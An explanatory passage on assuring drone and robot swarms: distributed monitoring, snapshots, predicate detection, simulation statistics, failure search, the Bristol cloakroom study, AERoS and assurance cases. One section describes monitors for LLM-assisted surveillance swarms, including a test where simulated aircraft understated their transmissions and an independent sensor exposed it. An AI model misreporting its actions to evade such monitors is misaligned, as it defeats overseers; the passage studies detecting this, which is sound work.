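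This problem is worse in a distributed system. Suppose two drones find the same enemy radar, and each drone's filter approves a strike because it correctly calculates that destroying the radar would justify the expected harm to civilians nearby. If both drones fire before either receives a message from the other, the second strike adds to the harm but gains nothing, because the first has already destroyed the radar.

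## Monitoring a system that no one sees whole

If each drone that struck the radar had carried a run-time monitor that checked only that drone's decisions, neither monitor would have reported anything wrong. To detect the double strike, or a third aircraft in the corridor, a monitor has to combine reports from several aircraft. It has to work out what was happening in different places at the same time, from reports that may arrive late, out of order or never. It doesn't have to act within a braking distance, as the filters do, because it doesn't override commands.

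### Ordering events by their messages

Time stamps show which of two events came first only if the clocks agree more closely than the gap between the events. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, worked out how much of the order the messages alone can establish. One event *happened before* another in any of these cases:

1. Both occurred on the same aircraft, in that order.
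2. One was the sending of a message and the other was its receipt.
3. A chain of such steps leads from one to the other.

If A enters and sends "inside", and B enters after receiving that message, A's entry happened before B's. If B and C each enter before hearing from the other, directly or through anyone else, engineers call their entries concurrent. Concurrent entries need not be simultaneous, since C may have entered a minute after B without the messages showing it.

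Lamport also gave each process a counter, called a logical clock. These counters can put all the events in a single order that agrees with the messages. Marzullo and Neiger (1991) point out in *Detection of Global State Predicates* that a single counter can't show which events were concurrent. They use vector clocks, in which each aircraft keeps one counter for every aircraft. It adds one to its own counter at each event and attaches the whole list to each message it sends. The receiver compares that list with its own and keeps the larger value for each counter.

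Suppose A enters, which makes its list (1, 0, 0). B receives A's message, which makes B's list (1, 1, 0), and then enters, which makes it (1, 2, 0). C enters without having received any messages, so its list is (0, 0, 1). B's list includes A's entry, so A entered before B. Neither B's list nor C's includes anything from the other, so their entries were concurrent. In a swarm of 200, though, every message has to carry 200 counters.

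### Piecing together a snapshot

A monitor for the corridor needs the state of the whole group, but the aircraft can't all record their states at the same instant. Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, compare the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds, too wide for one picture. The photographers have to combine several pictures, taken at slightly different moments, into a meaningful whole.

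Combining states that aircraft record at different moments can give a false picture of which permits they hold. Suppose aircraft A records that it holds permit 1, then sends the permit to aircraft C, which records its own state after receiving it. The combined record shows permit 1 in two places because it includes the receipt of a message but not its sending, which a consistent snapshot never does.

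Chandy and Lamport's algorithm prevents it with a special message called a marker:

1. Any aircraft can start. It records its own state and sends a marker on every outgoing link before it sends anything else.
2. An aircraft that receives its first marker records its own state, treats the link that brought the marker as empty, and sends markers in the same way.
3. It then records every message that arrives on each of its other links until that link's marker arrives. These messages were in flight.

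A now sends C a marker before it sends the permit. Links deliver messages in order, so C records its state before the permit arrives, and the snapshot shows permit 1 only with A.

The group may never have been in the state the snapshot shows. Suppose A records itself as in the corridor, sends its marker and leaves. B then enters, receives the marker and records itself as in the corridor. The snapshot shows both there, although they were never there together. Chandy and Lamport proved the weaker result that the group could have reached the recorded state from its state when recording began, and could have gone from there to its state when recording ended.

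A snapshot is enough to check a stable property, which stays true once it becomes true, such as a deadlock in which A and B each wait for the other to move first. If the snapshot shows the deadlock, it still exists when the recording ends, and if not, it didn't exist when the recording began. The presence of three aircraft in the corridor is not a stable property, because they leave again, so a snapshot can miss a real violation or show one that never happened.

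The algorithm also assumes that every message arrives. Phillips and colleagues tested drone radios that lost about 40% of messages. With radios like these, the algorithm would need to run on top of software that numbers the messages and resends the missing ones.

### "May have" and "must have"

For conditions that can become true and then false again, Marzullo and Neiger distinguish between those that *possibly* held and those that *definitely* held. A condition possibly held if it is true at some point in at least one order of events consistent with the logs and messages, and definitely held if it is true at some point in every such order.

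Suppose three aircraft cross the corridor, each logs its entry and exit, and they exchange no messages. Each has three stages: before entry, inside, and after exit. Nothing links one aircraft's events to another's, so all 3³ = 27 combinations of stages are consistent. In one of them all three aircraft are inside, so they may have exceeded the limit of two. *Fast and Work-Optimal Parallel Algorithms for Predicate Detection* (2020) gives the general maximum, which is mⁿ combinations for n processes with m states each.

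The logs don't prove that all three were in the corridor at once. The six events could have happened in 90 orders, and all three are inside together in 36 of them. In the other 54, such as those where A enters and leaves before anyone else arrives, the corridor never holds more than two. This doesn't make the probability 40%, because there is no reason to assume the orders are equally likely.

Messages can settle the question. Two rules cover the case where each aircraft crosses once:

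- All three *may* have been inside together if no aircraft's exit happened before another's entry.
- All three *must* have been inside together if each aircraft's entry happened before both of the others' exits.

If B receives A's "inside" message before entering, that rules out six of the 27 combinations, but A could still have left before B arrived. If every aircraft receives the other two's "inside" messages before it leaves, only 15 combinations remain, and every possible order of events passes through the one with all three inside. A message that arrives too late to keep C out can therefore still help prove that all three aircraft were inside at once.

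Accurate clocks would help too. Suppose each clock is off by at most one second, the last of the three entries is logged at 12:04:10, and the first exit is logged at 12:04:13. The last entry happened by 12:04:11 and the first exit no earlier than 12:04:12, so all three were inside together for at least a second. If the first exit were logged at 12:04:11, the monitor could report only that all three may have been inside together.

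### The cost of searching the logs

Listing the combinations works for three aircraft, but twenty aircraft that exchange no messages have 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion, even if each makes only one crossing.

Chase and Garg (1995) proved in *On Techniques and their Limitations for the Global Predicate Detection Problem* that deciding whether an arbitrary condition possibly held is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed combination quickly, but nobody has an algorithm that finds one quickly in every case, and most theorists think none exists. If each aircraft has one switch that it turns on at some point, and the aircraft exchange no messages, every combination of on and off is consistent. The monitor then has to decide whether any combination makes a logical formula true, which is the best-known NP-complete problem.

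Fortunately, counting is much easier. Chase and Garg found an efficient way to detect conditions of the form

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ < C

where each xᵢ is a number stored on a different aircraft and C is a constant. They turn the recorded events into a network of pipes and compute the largest flow it can carry, which reveals the lowest value the sum could have had. For the four-aircraft corridor, let xᵢ be 1 when aircraft i is outside and 0 when it is inside. More than two aircraft are inside exactly when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ < 2.

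The corridor also allows a simpler method. *Fast and Work-Optimal Parallel Algorithms for Predicate Detection* explains that a condition such as "A is inside and B is inside and C is inside" possibly held if the monitor can find a suitable state for each aircraft, with every pair of those states concurrent. The monitor can test each set of three aircraft separately. There are four such sets for four aircraft and 1,140 for twenty, which is few enough to test easily. The number would grow quickly if the limit were ten aircraft instead of two.

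A more general approach, which Garg helped to develop in *Techniques and Applications of Computation Slicing*, discards the parts of the record that can't contain the condition and searches only the rest. In experiments, this reduced time and memory exponentially. Finding the smallest part to keep is NP-complete for arbitrary conditions, so a designer would do better to write group limits as counts where possible.

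### Where the monitor runs

The simplest arrangement is a central monitor that receives every aircraft's reports. Each report reaches it in only one message trip, but Marzullo and Neiger note that if messages can take any length of time, so can detection. They could guarantee a maximum detection time only for systems with roughly synchronised clocks and a limit on message delay. If the monitor fails or a jammer cuts it off, the group has no monitoring.

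Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL Monitoring*, removed the centre. Each component has its own monitor, which starts with the full requirement in linear temporal logic, fills in the parts it can observe and sends the partly evaluated formula to a monitor that can fill in more. One of their examples has the same form as a corridor violation, "eventually A, B and C are all inside":

| Step | Aircraft inside | Progress towards a verdict |
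|---|---|---|
| 0 | A and B | C's monitor observes that C is outside, so the condition is false so far |
| 1 | A, B and C | C's monitor confirms its own part and sends A's monitor the rest: were A and B inside at step 1? |
| 2 | None | A's monitor checks its memory, confirms its part and asks B's monitor about B |
| 3 | None | B's monitor checks its memory and reports that the condition was met |

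Each formula also includes the possibility that the condition comes true later, in case the answer is no. The violation lasted one step and ended before any monitor could report it, but the monitors caught it because each one stores recent events. Bauer and Falcone proved that the monitors reach every verdict a central monitor would, that the delay in steps is at most the number of monitors, and that each monitor needs to store only that many past events.

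In a comparison using three components, decentralised monitors sent about a quarter as many messages as a central monitor for randomly generated requirements, and between 4% and 22% as many for common patterns of requirement. On average, runs had to be 5% to 19% longer for the decentralised monitors to reach a verdict on the random requirements, and less than 1% longer for the common patterns.

The comparison overstates these savings because its central monitor receives a report from every component at every step, even when nothing has changed. If four aircraft in the corridor reported only their entries and exits, they would send a central monitor eight messages in total.

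The decentralised messages are also larger. *Efficient and Generalized Decentralized Monitoring of Regular Languages* (2014), a later comparison, measures the size of messages as well as their number. It counts 3 bits for an event made up of three yes-or-no facts and 5 bits for each symbol in a formula, so the original eight-symbol formula in the example takes 40 bits. A quarter as many messages, each 13 times as long, would carry more than three times as much data. The number of messages may still matter more on a radio that spends most of its time on the fixed overhead of each message.

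This method has no central monitor, but it still doesn't tolerate failures. Bauer and Falcone assume a synchronous bus, like those in cars and aircraft, on which every message arrives by the next step. A monitor doesn't keep a copy of a formula it has sent, so if the message is lost, the evidence in it can be lost too. If A's monitor failed at step 2 in the example, no other monitor could confirm that A had been inside, and the system would never reach a verdict.

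A hierarchy is a compromise between these arrangements. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for simulated intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) swarms, in which large language models (LLMs) do the high-level planning. Each aircraft has a monitor for its own limits, a coordinator combines the reports from each squad, and a mission monitor combines the squads' results.

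Squads can send fewer messages by summarizing, but each summary must include the information the next level needs. If one squad reports that it had at most two aircraft inside and another that it had at most one, the mission monitor can't determine whether those peaks coincided unless the reports also include times or ordering information.

| Arrangement | Messages | Delay | Effect of a failure |
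|---|---|---|---|
| Central monitor | All reports go to one place | One message trip | Losing the centre stops all group monitoring |
| Hierarchy | Reports go to squad coordinators, which send summaries upwards | Two trips | Losing a coordinator hides one squad, but losing the top stops checks across squads |
| Monitors that pass formulas | Fewer than a centre that receives constant reports, but larger | Up to one step per monitor | Losing one monitor can block any verdict that depends on its aircraft |

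The central monitor is the obvious choice for a small group within radio range of a reliable base. Passing formulas works better for components on a dependable network inside one vehicle, which is roughly the setting Bauer and Falcone designed it for, than for drones under jamming.

### Why a monitor needs to say "unknown"

If a monitor could report only "satisfied" or "violated", its verdict would be a guess for most of a mission, so Bauer and Falcone use three verdicts. The monitor reports "true" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the requirement, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "unknown" otherwise.

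The verdict on the corridor's safety requirement is "unknown" while a third aircraft might still enter, and "false" once one does. If the progress requirement had no deadline, its verdict would stay "unknown" forever in a model where aircraft could keep arriving.

In these cases the verdict is unknown because it depends on future events. It can also be unknown because evidence about the past is missing, which cannot happen on a synchronous bus that loses no messages. If a monitor has received "inside" from A and B and nothing from C, C might be waiting, or it might be in the corridor with a jammed radio. A monitor that reported "no violation so far" would be treating missing evidence as evidence that C is waiting. Sending only changes saves many messages in the corridor example, but it makes this problem worse because silence is then normal.

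Kekatos and colleagues attach a second value to each verdict to indicate how complete the evidence is. A violation stands even if some reports are missing, as long as the reports that prove it have arrived. The monitor changes a finding of no violation to "unknown" unless the evidence is complete. The coordinators pass this information upwards. In one test with two squads of three, the researchers deleted a report inside one squad. The mission monitor returned "unknown", while a version that ignored completeness reported no violation.

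The rule about violations has an exception for the corridor. If A's entry report arrives but its exit report is lost, a monitor will keep counting A as inside and may wrongly report a violation when a third aircraft enters. Since lost reports can also hide extra entries, the monitor should then return "unknown" rather than confirm or rule out a violation.

### The surveillance-swarm test

The July 2026 study by Kekatos and colleagues includes a test much like the corridor. Three simulated aircraft each have permission to enter a zone, but together they exceed the number allowed in it. The team compared three kinds of monitoring under three conditions: no fault, one lost entry report, and one aircraft silenced by jamming. The limit was exceeded every time, so any monitor that reported no violation was wrong.

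| Monitoring | No fault | One report lost | One aircraft jammed | False all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors on single aircraft | All-clear | All-clear | All-clear | 3 |
| Ordinary central monitor | Violation | All-clear | All-clear | 2 |
| Monitor that tracks missing evidence | Violation | Unknown | Unknown | 0 |

The result in the first row follows from the set-up, because a monitor on one aircraft can't represent a limit on the group, and the team recorded an all-clear whenever every aircraft reported that it had followed its own rules. The ordinary central monitor failed because it counted only the two aircraft whose reports had arrived.

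The evidence-tracking monitor uses two signals. Reports are numbered, so a gap in the numbers shows that one is missing. A clock at the mission monitor ticks every second even when no aircraft is transmitting, so the monitor can detect that an aircraft has stopped transmitting. In a separate scenario, the team switched off each signal in turn. The monitor wrongly gave the all-clear after a lost report when the gap check was off, and after jamming when the clock was off.

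This monitor detected no more violations than the ordinary one, and both found the excess only when nothing went wrong. Unlike the ordinary monitor, it reported when it couldn't determine whether there was a violation, which is valuable to a commander deciding whether to send in a fourth aircraft.

The results assume that aircraft report their actions accurately, though they may fall silent, and that no attacker can impersonate an aircraft or tamper with the mission monitor. In one exploratory test, the team relaxed the assumption of accurate reporting and had aircraft understate how much they had transmitted. The aircraft reported 800 bytes in total against a limit of 900, while an independent radio sensor measured 1,200. The monitor detected the discrepancy because it had the sensor's measurement. A corridor would need a similar independent measurement, such as a radar count of aircraft.

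The team guarantees delivery of a report only once a squad coordinator has stored it, and lists loss before that point as a remaining risk. That leaves out the radio link from the aircraft, which is the link most exposed to a jammer. The study also has an event for entering a zone but none for leaving it, so the airspace test seems to count entries within a period instead of aircraft inside at one moment. It therefore doesn't test the problem of lost exit reports.

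The authors evaluated their own system, and only in simulation. They describe the tests as controlled experiments on the design and say that the perfect scores don't measure accuracy in operation. In a further 500 randomised missions, each with a violation and one lost report, the ordinary monitor gave a false all-clear every time and theirs never did. Repeating the test adds less evidence than it appears to, because deleting a report that the ordinary monitor needs will make it fail every time.

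The silence check also needs a time limit, and a longer limit reduces false reports but delays detection. In 300 simulated missions with irregular delays, a two-second limit caused about 2.9 false reports of silence per mission. A five-second limit reduced this to about 0.5 and still detected jamming in about four seconds. A ten-second limit eliminated the false reports but took about nine seconds to detect jamming, in which time an aircraft flying at 20 m/s covers 180 metres. The commander also has to decide in advance what to do when the verdict is "unknown". If the rule is to keep everyone out of the zone until the evidence is complete, an enemy can close the zone by jamming one aircraft.

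## Simulation, physical trials and the safety argument

All the proofs so far rest on assumptions about the real world, such as that the radio never delivers a message nobody sent, or that the aircraft can brake at 2.5 m/s². An engineer can run the aircraft's real software in a simulation that includes the wind, sensor noise and patchy radio her proof left out, but she learns only about the runs she tries.

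Even crude simulators reveal many robotics bugs, according to *RoboVAST* (2026), which describes a system for running simulation tests in bulk. It also lists some persistent problems: simulators differ from reality, failures are hard to reproduce, and the computing is expensive.

### What a sample can show

Suppose the engineer simulates the corridor many times with random message delays and counts the runs in which a third aircraft enters. That share estimates the true failure rate, and Hoeffding's bound gives a number of independent runs that is always enough for a chosen accuracy:

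n = ⌈ln(2/α) / (2δ²)⌉

Here δ is the error she will accept, 1 − α is the confidence she wants, and the brackets mean rounding up. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, she needs 18,445 runs. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) uses this formula in statistical model checking, which uses sampled runs to estimate how likely a requirement is to hold, instead of searching every state.

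The number of aircraft doesn't appear in the formula, so twenty aircraft need no more runs than four, although each run takes longer to compute. Sampling therefore avoids the state explosion, which makes it attractive for swarms. Herd, Luck and colleagues proposed it in *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems* (2015) for estimating how likely emergent behaviours are. Raising the confidence to 99% requires fairly few extra runs, for a total of 26,492, but halving the error quadruples the number of runs.

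An error of 0.01 is too coarse for rare failures. If the corridor rule fails once in 10,000 runs, the engineer learns only that the rate is probably below about 1%. She can do better if she sees no failures at all. With a true failure rate of p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
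|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

These limits apply only to the conditions she sampled. If she simulated 3,000 crossings in which messages went missing independently, she has learned nothing about a jammer that blocks them all at once. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) derives limits of this kind under the stated assumption that the simulator exactly reproduces the robot's real behaviour, which no simulator does. She must also start the count again whenever she changes the software, because the old runs tested a different program.

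The runs have to be independent too. *V-Formation via Model Predictive Control* (2020) reports that a flock formed a V in 95% of 8,000 experiments, with an error of at most 0.05 at 99% confidence. This bound is looser than necessary, since the formula above gives an error of about 0.018 for 8,000 runs. But the paper then counts the successive states within each flight as roughly 80,000 independent samples and claims an error of 0.016. Successive states of one flight depend heavily on each other, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent samples.

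### Searching for failures

Most runs in a random sample are uneventful flights. If each message in the corridor were late once in a million times, the original rule would fail in about four runs in a million, and 3,000 random runs would almost certainly miss the failure. A tester who deliberately delays B's message to C finds it on the first attempt. Search methods automate this by using the results of earlier tests to choose later ones that are more likely to make the group fail.

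In *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, Wei, Timmis and Alexander (2017) tested a simulated flock of ten robots that had to cross a six-metre square together. Each test was an arrangement of obstacles. Over 20 generations, a genetic algorithm favoured the arrangements that disrupted the flock most, then combined and altered them at random. The team defined 20 types of split, based on the relative speed and direction of the two parts of the flock.

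With 8,000 simulated runs for each method, the evolved tests produced 17 of the 20 types and random tests produced 9, all among those 17. The comparison slightly favors the genetic algorithm, because the team had already used many other runs to tune it. The types are only bands of speed and angle, so 17 types may not mean 17 bugs. A second comparison, of how badly the flock performed, is less fair. The team compared 100 evolved tests, produced by 50 generations of selection, with 100 picked at random from 5,000, when they could have used the 100 in which the flock performed worst.

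In *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, Jung, Ahad and colleagues searched for failures that an enemy could cause. They added hostile drones to simulations of four published swarm algorithms. The hostile drones try to manoeuvre the swarm into a crash or make its mission take more than twice as long as usual, without ramming any of its drones.

Software testers often guide their search for flaws by how much of the code their tests have run, but a drone repeats the same code constantly, so a few tests cover most of it. Jung and colleagues instead reran missions with small changes to estimate how much a hostile drone influenced each of the others, and steered the search towards new patterns of influence. They searched for 24 hours per algorithm and found 42 flaws with 15 underlying causes. The algorithms' developers confirmed all 42 flaws. In one algorithm, where drones bid for tasks, a crashed drone could still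 win a task, and the swarm would then wait for it forever.

The repairs also interfered with each other. In another algorithm, one fix made the drones wait for stragglers and another made them avoid obstacles more readily. Each fix worked on its own, but together they often left the swarm stuck near obstacles. The team then weakened two of the adjustments and searched for another 24 hours without finding a flaw. This is encouraging, although they had used the same search to tune the repair.

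*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) chooses tests for teams of neural networks by comparing the agents' own predictions of reward. Agents trained on a shared reward should predict about the same total reward from the same situation. If one predicts 100 and another predicts 20, they may be about to work against each other, so the tester runs that case. Comparing predictions requires no simulation, so the tester can discard the other cases with little computation. In most of the set-ups tried, this method exposed more failures than random or genetic testing alone. It might still miss a failure like the one in the corridor, because B and C would both wrongly predict a safe crossing and their predictions would agree.

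Testers can't script everything in advance, however they choose their cases. In *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2026) point out that collaborating robots behave differently from run to run and that the group's make-up may change during a mission. Their tool therefore selects each step while the test is running.

A search for failures doesn't produce a failure rate, because the tester deliberately chooses bad cases. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, since the swarm may be sound or the search may have covered the wrong cases. *Revealing Safety-Critical Scenarios for UTM via Transformer* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trained network found vulnerabilities in a central drone-traffic platform over eight times as efficiently as expert-guided testing. This result doesn't show how many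 vulnerabilities remain.

### The Bristol cloakroom

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) at the University of Bristol checked several kinds of evidence against one another in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, a study of robots that would store and fetch coats at public events. The test version had five robots, each 25 cm wide, in a room 3.7 metres square. Each robot wandered at random until it found one of three carriers, which are small platforms for moving coats. It then lifted the carrier and wandered until it reached a delivery area along one wall. A fire exit was on the other side of the room.

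The team set three main requirements. No robot may enter a red zone in front of the exit, no more than one may be in an amber buffer around it, and fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery area. (One robot out of five is already 20%, so the third requirement allows none.)

| Level | Amount of testing | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Low-fidelity simulation | 1,000 runs | Simplified carriers and perfect object recognition |
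| High-fidelity simulation | 10 runs | Gravity, friction, collisions and noise, using the code that the real robots run |
| Physical robots | 5 runs | The real hardware, tracked by an external camera system |
| Formal models | About 55 properties | The swarm's behaviour over time, built from the simulation data |

Each run lasted 200 seconds. Robots entered the red zone in both simulations and in the physical trials. In the formal model built from the low-fidelity data, the model checker PRISM produced a counterexample that reached the red zone at step 11 of 200. The levels disagreed about how long the robots stayed:

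| Average time per run | High-fidelity simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The low-fidelity model was further off, with a robot in the red zone at only 14 of its 200 steps.

A developer can rely on the agreement about the red zone, because one real robot in front of the exit is enough to show that the design fails. The failure is unsurprising, since the robots had no instruction to avoid the exit and the red zone covers about 11% of the floor. If five robots were scattered evenly at random, at least one would be in the zone 46% of the time, or for 91 seconds of each run. The study therefore shows how to combine the methods better than it shows that they can find subtle faults. If no robot had entered the zone, the evidence would have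 been much weaker, because five physical runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%.

The differences in time are harder to interpret. Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute them to the robots' random movement and to small inaccuracies that accumulate during a simulation, and say that enough physical trials to settle the matter would cost too much. Gaps in the tracking may also have contributed. The cameras sometimes lost a robot, for instance when it was underneath a carrier, and in the worst case they recorded positions only 79% of the time. The longest gap was 22.8 seconds. The team used the nearest available measurement for each second, so the position used for the middle of that gap could have been measured 11 seconds earlier or later. The physical robots spent longer in the zones on all three measures, which suggests a real difference, but all three measures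 come from the same five runs.

The formal models are a fourth level of checking, but they add less independent evidence than that suggests, because the team built them by averaging the simulation data over all the runs and sorting some of it into bands. When a model puts a robot in the red zone, the result therefore mostly reflects the simulator's output. The models did show that robots in the low-fidelity simulator spent more time avoiding things than working, which could lead to livelock. Feedback from the verification engineers also led the designers to add a missing drop-off stage to that simulator.

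Abeywickrama and colleagues propose putting a radio beacon at the exit so the robots can keep away from it, and then repeating the checks. Larger tasks will be harder to check this way. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), which compares several robotics projects, lists extending such cross-checking beyond narrowly defined tasks as an open problem for human-robot teams.

### AERoS, stage by stage

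The cloakroom's requirements came from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. Abeywickrama, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, describe a process for gathering evidence about a swarm's safety while engineers develop it:

| Stage | Inputs | Activities | Evidence produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Hazard analysis, and descriptions of the environment, the robots and the intended group behaviour | Decide which safety requirements apply to the swarm as a whole | List of swarm-level requirements |
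| 2. Safety requirements | That list | Turn it into measurable limits, then check them by expert review and simulation | Validated safety requirements |
| 3. Data | Safety requirements | Specify the test conditions, the measurements, and what each robot can know | Justification of the data, log of assumptions |
| 4. Group behaviour | Requirements, test environment and limits on information | Write the individual robots' rules and test the resulting group behaviour | Candidate algorithm, design log, test results |
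| 5. Verification | Algorithm, safety requirements and test scenarios | Check each requirement with a suitable method | Verification results and log |
| 6. Deployment | Verified algorithm, system descriptions and realistic operating scenarios | Install it on the robots and test them | Log of expected errors, results of physical tests |

At each stage the developers also write an argument that links the evidence to a safety claim, and together the six arguments form the swarm's safety case. The developers can return to an earlier stage whenever a test reveals a problem.

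The process adapts AMLAS, guidance from the University of York for systems that contain machine learning. AMLAS covers components that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, where much of the risk lies in the training data and the trained model. *AERoS* keeps AMLAS's six stages but treats interaction between robots as the source of complexity.

This changes the third and fourth stages most. In the third, developers still check that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, but also record what information each robot can have. The cloakroom robots, for example, can exchange data only within five metres. In the fourth, instead of training a model, developers can write the rules by hand, copy them from nature or evolve them.

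The second stage also allows for damage, since a large swarm will usually contain some faulty robots. One requirement limits the increase in stationary robots to 10% when half the wheels fail on half the robots. Another allows the swarm to operate only where people carry devices that reveal their location to the robots, which would be hard to require of guests at a party. The team validated every safety requirement in simulation except this one.

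The paper doesn't work through the whole process for one swarm and leaves that for future work. The later cloakroom study supplies some verification results and a physical test, but the swarm did not meet its requirements, so the developers would have to return to the design stage.

### An assurance case for the corridor

The corridor's original message rule can't support an assurance case, because it has a known counterexample. The permit rule can. Its top claim might be that, on a stated kind of mission, there is an acceptably small chance that more than two of the four aircraft will ever be inside together. The developer would have to support at least these claims:

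| Supporting claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Two aircraft can safely share this corridor | Flight trials and analysis of how accurately they hold their positions |
| If each aircraft keeps its promises about permits and the radio never duplicates or invents one, at most two are inside | The proof for any number of aircraft |
| Each aircraft's program keeps those promises | Model checking of the program and tests on the real computer |
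| The radio and the aircraft behave as the proof assumes wherever the mission takes place | Radio trials, simulation and failure searches |
| If an assumption fails, the aircraft respond safely | Tests with deliberate faults, and the monitor's records |

The fourth claim would be the hardest to support. Someone has to specify the places, weather and radio conditions it covers, and every test samples only some of them. A thousand crossings without a failure on a test range limit the failure rate there to about 0.3%, but no enemy was trying to forge a permit during those tests. An enemy also chooses when and how to interfere, so the engineer has no fixed set of conditions to sample at random. Digital signatures would make forgery much harder, but the claim would then depend on no enemy capturing an aircraft and its keys.

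The developer can make the safety case easier to argue by limiting what it claims. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) reports that a group discussing nuclear robots concluded that the case should limit its safety claims to specific parts of the system. For the corridor, the developer could claim only that the permit code is safe, and argue separately that the aircraft get through.

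### Standards for single robots

Standards for autonomous systems mostly follow the V-model, according to *AERoS*. In this approach, engineers start with requirements, then design and build the system, and test it before deployment. They normally divide the requirements among the components, so that each has its own specification to meet.

Fixed requirements such as "at most two inside" and "keep the fire exit clear" make sense for a swarm, but a group requirement can be hard to divide among the agents. An engineer can give each part of a braking system a share of the stopping distance, but she can't divide a flock's tendency to stay together among ten robots in the same way. Developers also often tune a swarm's rules by trial and error, so they settle the final rules during testing, not before it. When a designer can divide the group requirement into local promises, as with the permits,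 a swarm fits the V-model much better.

Existing robot standards also focus on individual machines. ISO 13482 covers service robots and ISO 10218 covers industrial ones, but neither covers safety properties that arise from interactions within a group. In 2023, AERoS also reviewed newer guidance, including UL 4600 and a concept paper from the European aviation regulator, and found that none of it was aimed at robot swarms.

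Certification was still unsettled in 2026, even for simpler systems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists as open problems both how to demonstrate acceptable assurance for autonomy in nuclear settings and how to move from benchmark tests to industrial use. AERoS offers developers a method, but it is guidance from researchers and sets no pass mark that a regulator could enforce.

*AERoS* also calls for standards under which certification continues after deployment, because autonomous systems keep changing. A regulator would need to decide which evidence each change invalidates. Adding a fifth aircraft to the corridor wouldn't require a new proof of the permit rule, because the existing proof covers any number of aircraft. But it would increase radio traffic, so the developer would have to repeat the radio trials.

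## Reconstructing an incident and attributing responsibility

Suppose the four aircraft fly with the original message rule, three of them end up in the corridor together, and an auditor has to establish how it happened. She needs to know what information each aircraft had when it decided, and what would have happened if one of them had decided differently. She can answer these questions only if the aircraft were recording the right data before the incident.

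### What each aircraft has to record

For C's decision to enter, a useful record might contain the following:

| Item | C's record | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A inside, B and D not inside | See what C based its decision on |
| Decision | Entered at 12:04:08 | Check it against the rule |
| Messages received | A's message 1 at 12:04:05, B's message 1 at 12:04:09 | See that B's message arrived after C had entered |
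| Messages sent | C's message 1, "inside", at 12:04:08 | Look for the same message in the other logs |
| Software version | 2.3 | Rerun the same program with different inputs |
| Clock error | At most 0.2 seconds | Work out how far to trust times from different aircraft |

The message numbers let the auditor match entries across the logs. If B's log shows that it sent message 1 at 12:04:06 and its clock is equally accurate, the message took between 2.6 and 3.4 seconds to reach C. Without the numbers, if the aircraft crossed several times that day, an "inside" from B in C's log could belong to any of B's crossings. The vector clocks used for monitoring would also show which events could have influenced which.

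A lost message appears only in the sender's log. Suppose aircraft B numbers its messages to aircraft C, and B's recorder is destroyed. If C received message 2 but not message 1, the gap in C's log still shows that a message was lost. If message 1 was the last one B sent, no surviving log shows that B sent it. Each aircraft could attach copies of its latest log entries to its messages so that neighbouring aircraft record them too, but this adds radio traffic.

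In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, to continuously store sensor data and relevant internal state. With four such recorders, the auditor could see what information each aircraft had, but she would still need the message numbers to trace the breach from one aircraft to another.

Components can sometimes do part of the diagnosis without anyone collecting all the logs. Reinecke and Schupp propose that components renegotiate their contracts. For example, if a wind turbine misses its target because another turbine upstream slows its wind by 30%, it can calculate that the slowdown must be at most 12% and send the upstream turbine that limit. However, the method looks for corrections only among the things that neighbours control, so a turbine with a worn rotor would still request a change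 from its neighbour.

### Removing one aircraft at a time

Lawyers often use the but-for test, which counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. If A, B and C are inside and D stays out regardless, removing any one of the three leaves two, which is within the limit, so each entry is a but-for cause of exceeding it.

If all four aircraft enter, removing any one still leaves three, so no single entry passes the test. An auditor who checked the aircraft one by one would clear all of them.

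Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, which first appeared in 2003, replace this yes-or-no answer with a degree of responsibility. If k is the smallest number of other changes needed before an action becomes decisive, its degree is

1 / (k + 1)

In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) gives the example of an election won 11–0. Five other voters have to switch sides before one vote is decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In the four-aircraft breach, one other aircraft has to stay out before one aircraft's entry is decisive, so k is 1 and each aircraft's degree is 1/2.

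The Shapley value, from game theory, instead divides a fixed total. The calculation adds the four aircraft to the corridor in a random order and assigns the whole breach to the one that takes the number above two. This is always the third, and each aircraft is equally likely to be third, so each has a share of 1/4.

| Aircraft that entered | Degree of responsibility, each | Sum of degrees | Shapley share, each | Sum of shares |
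|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 20 | 1/18 | 1.1 | 1/20 | 1 |

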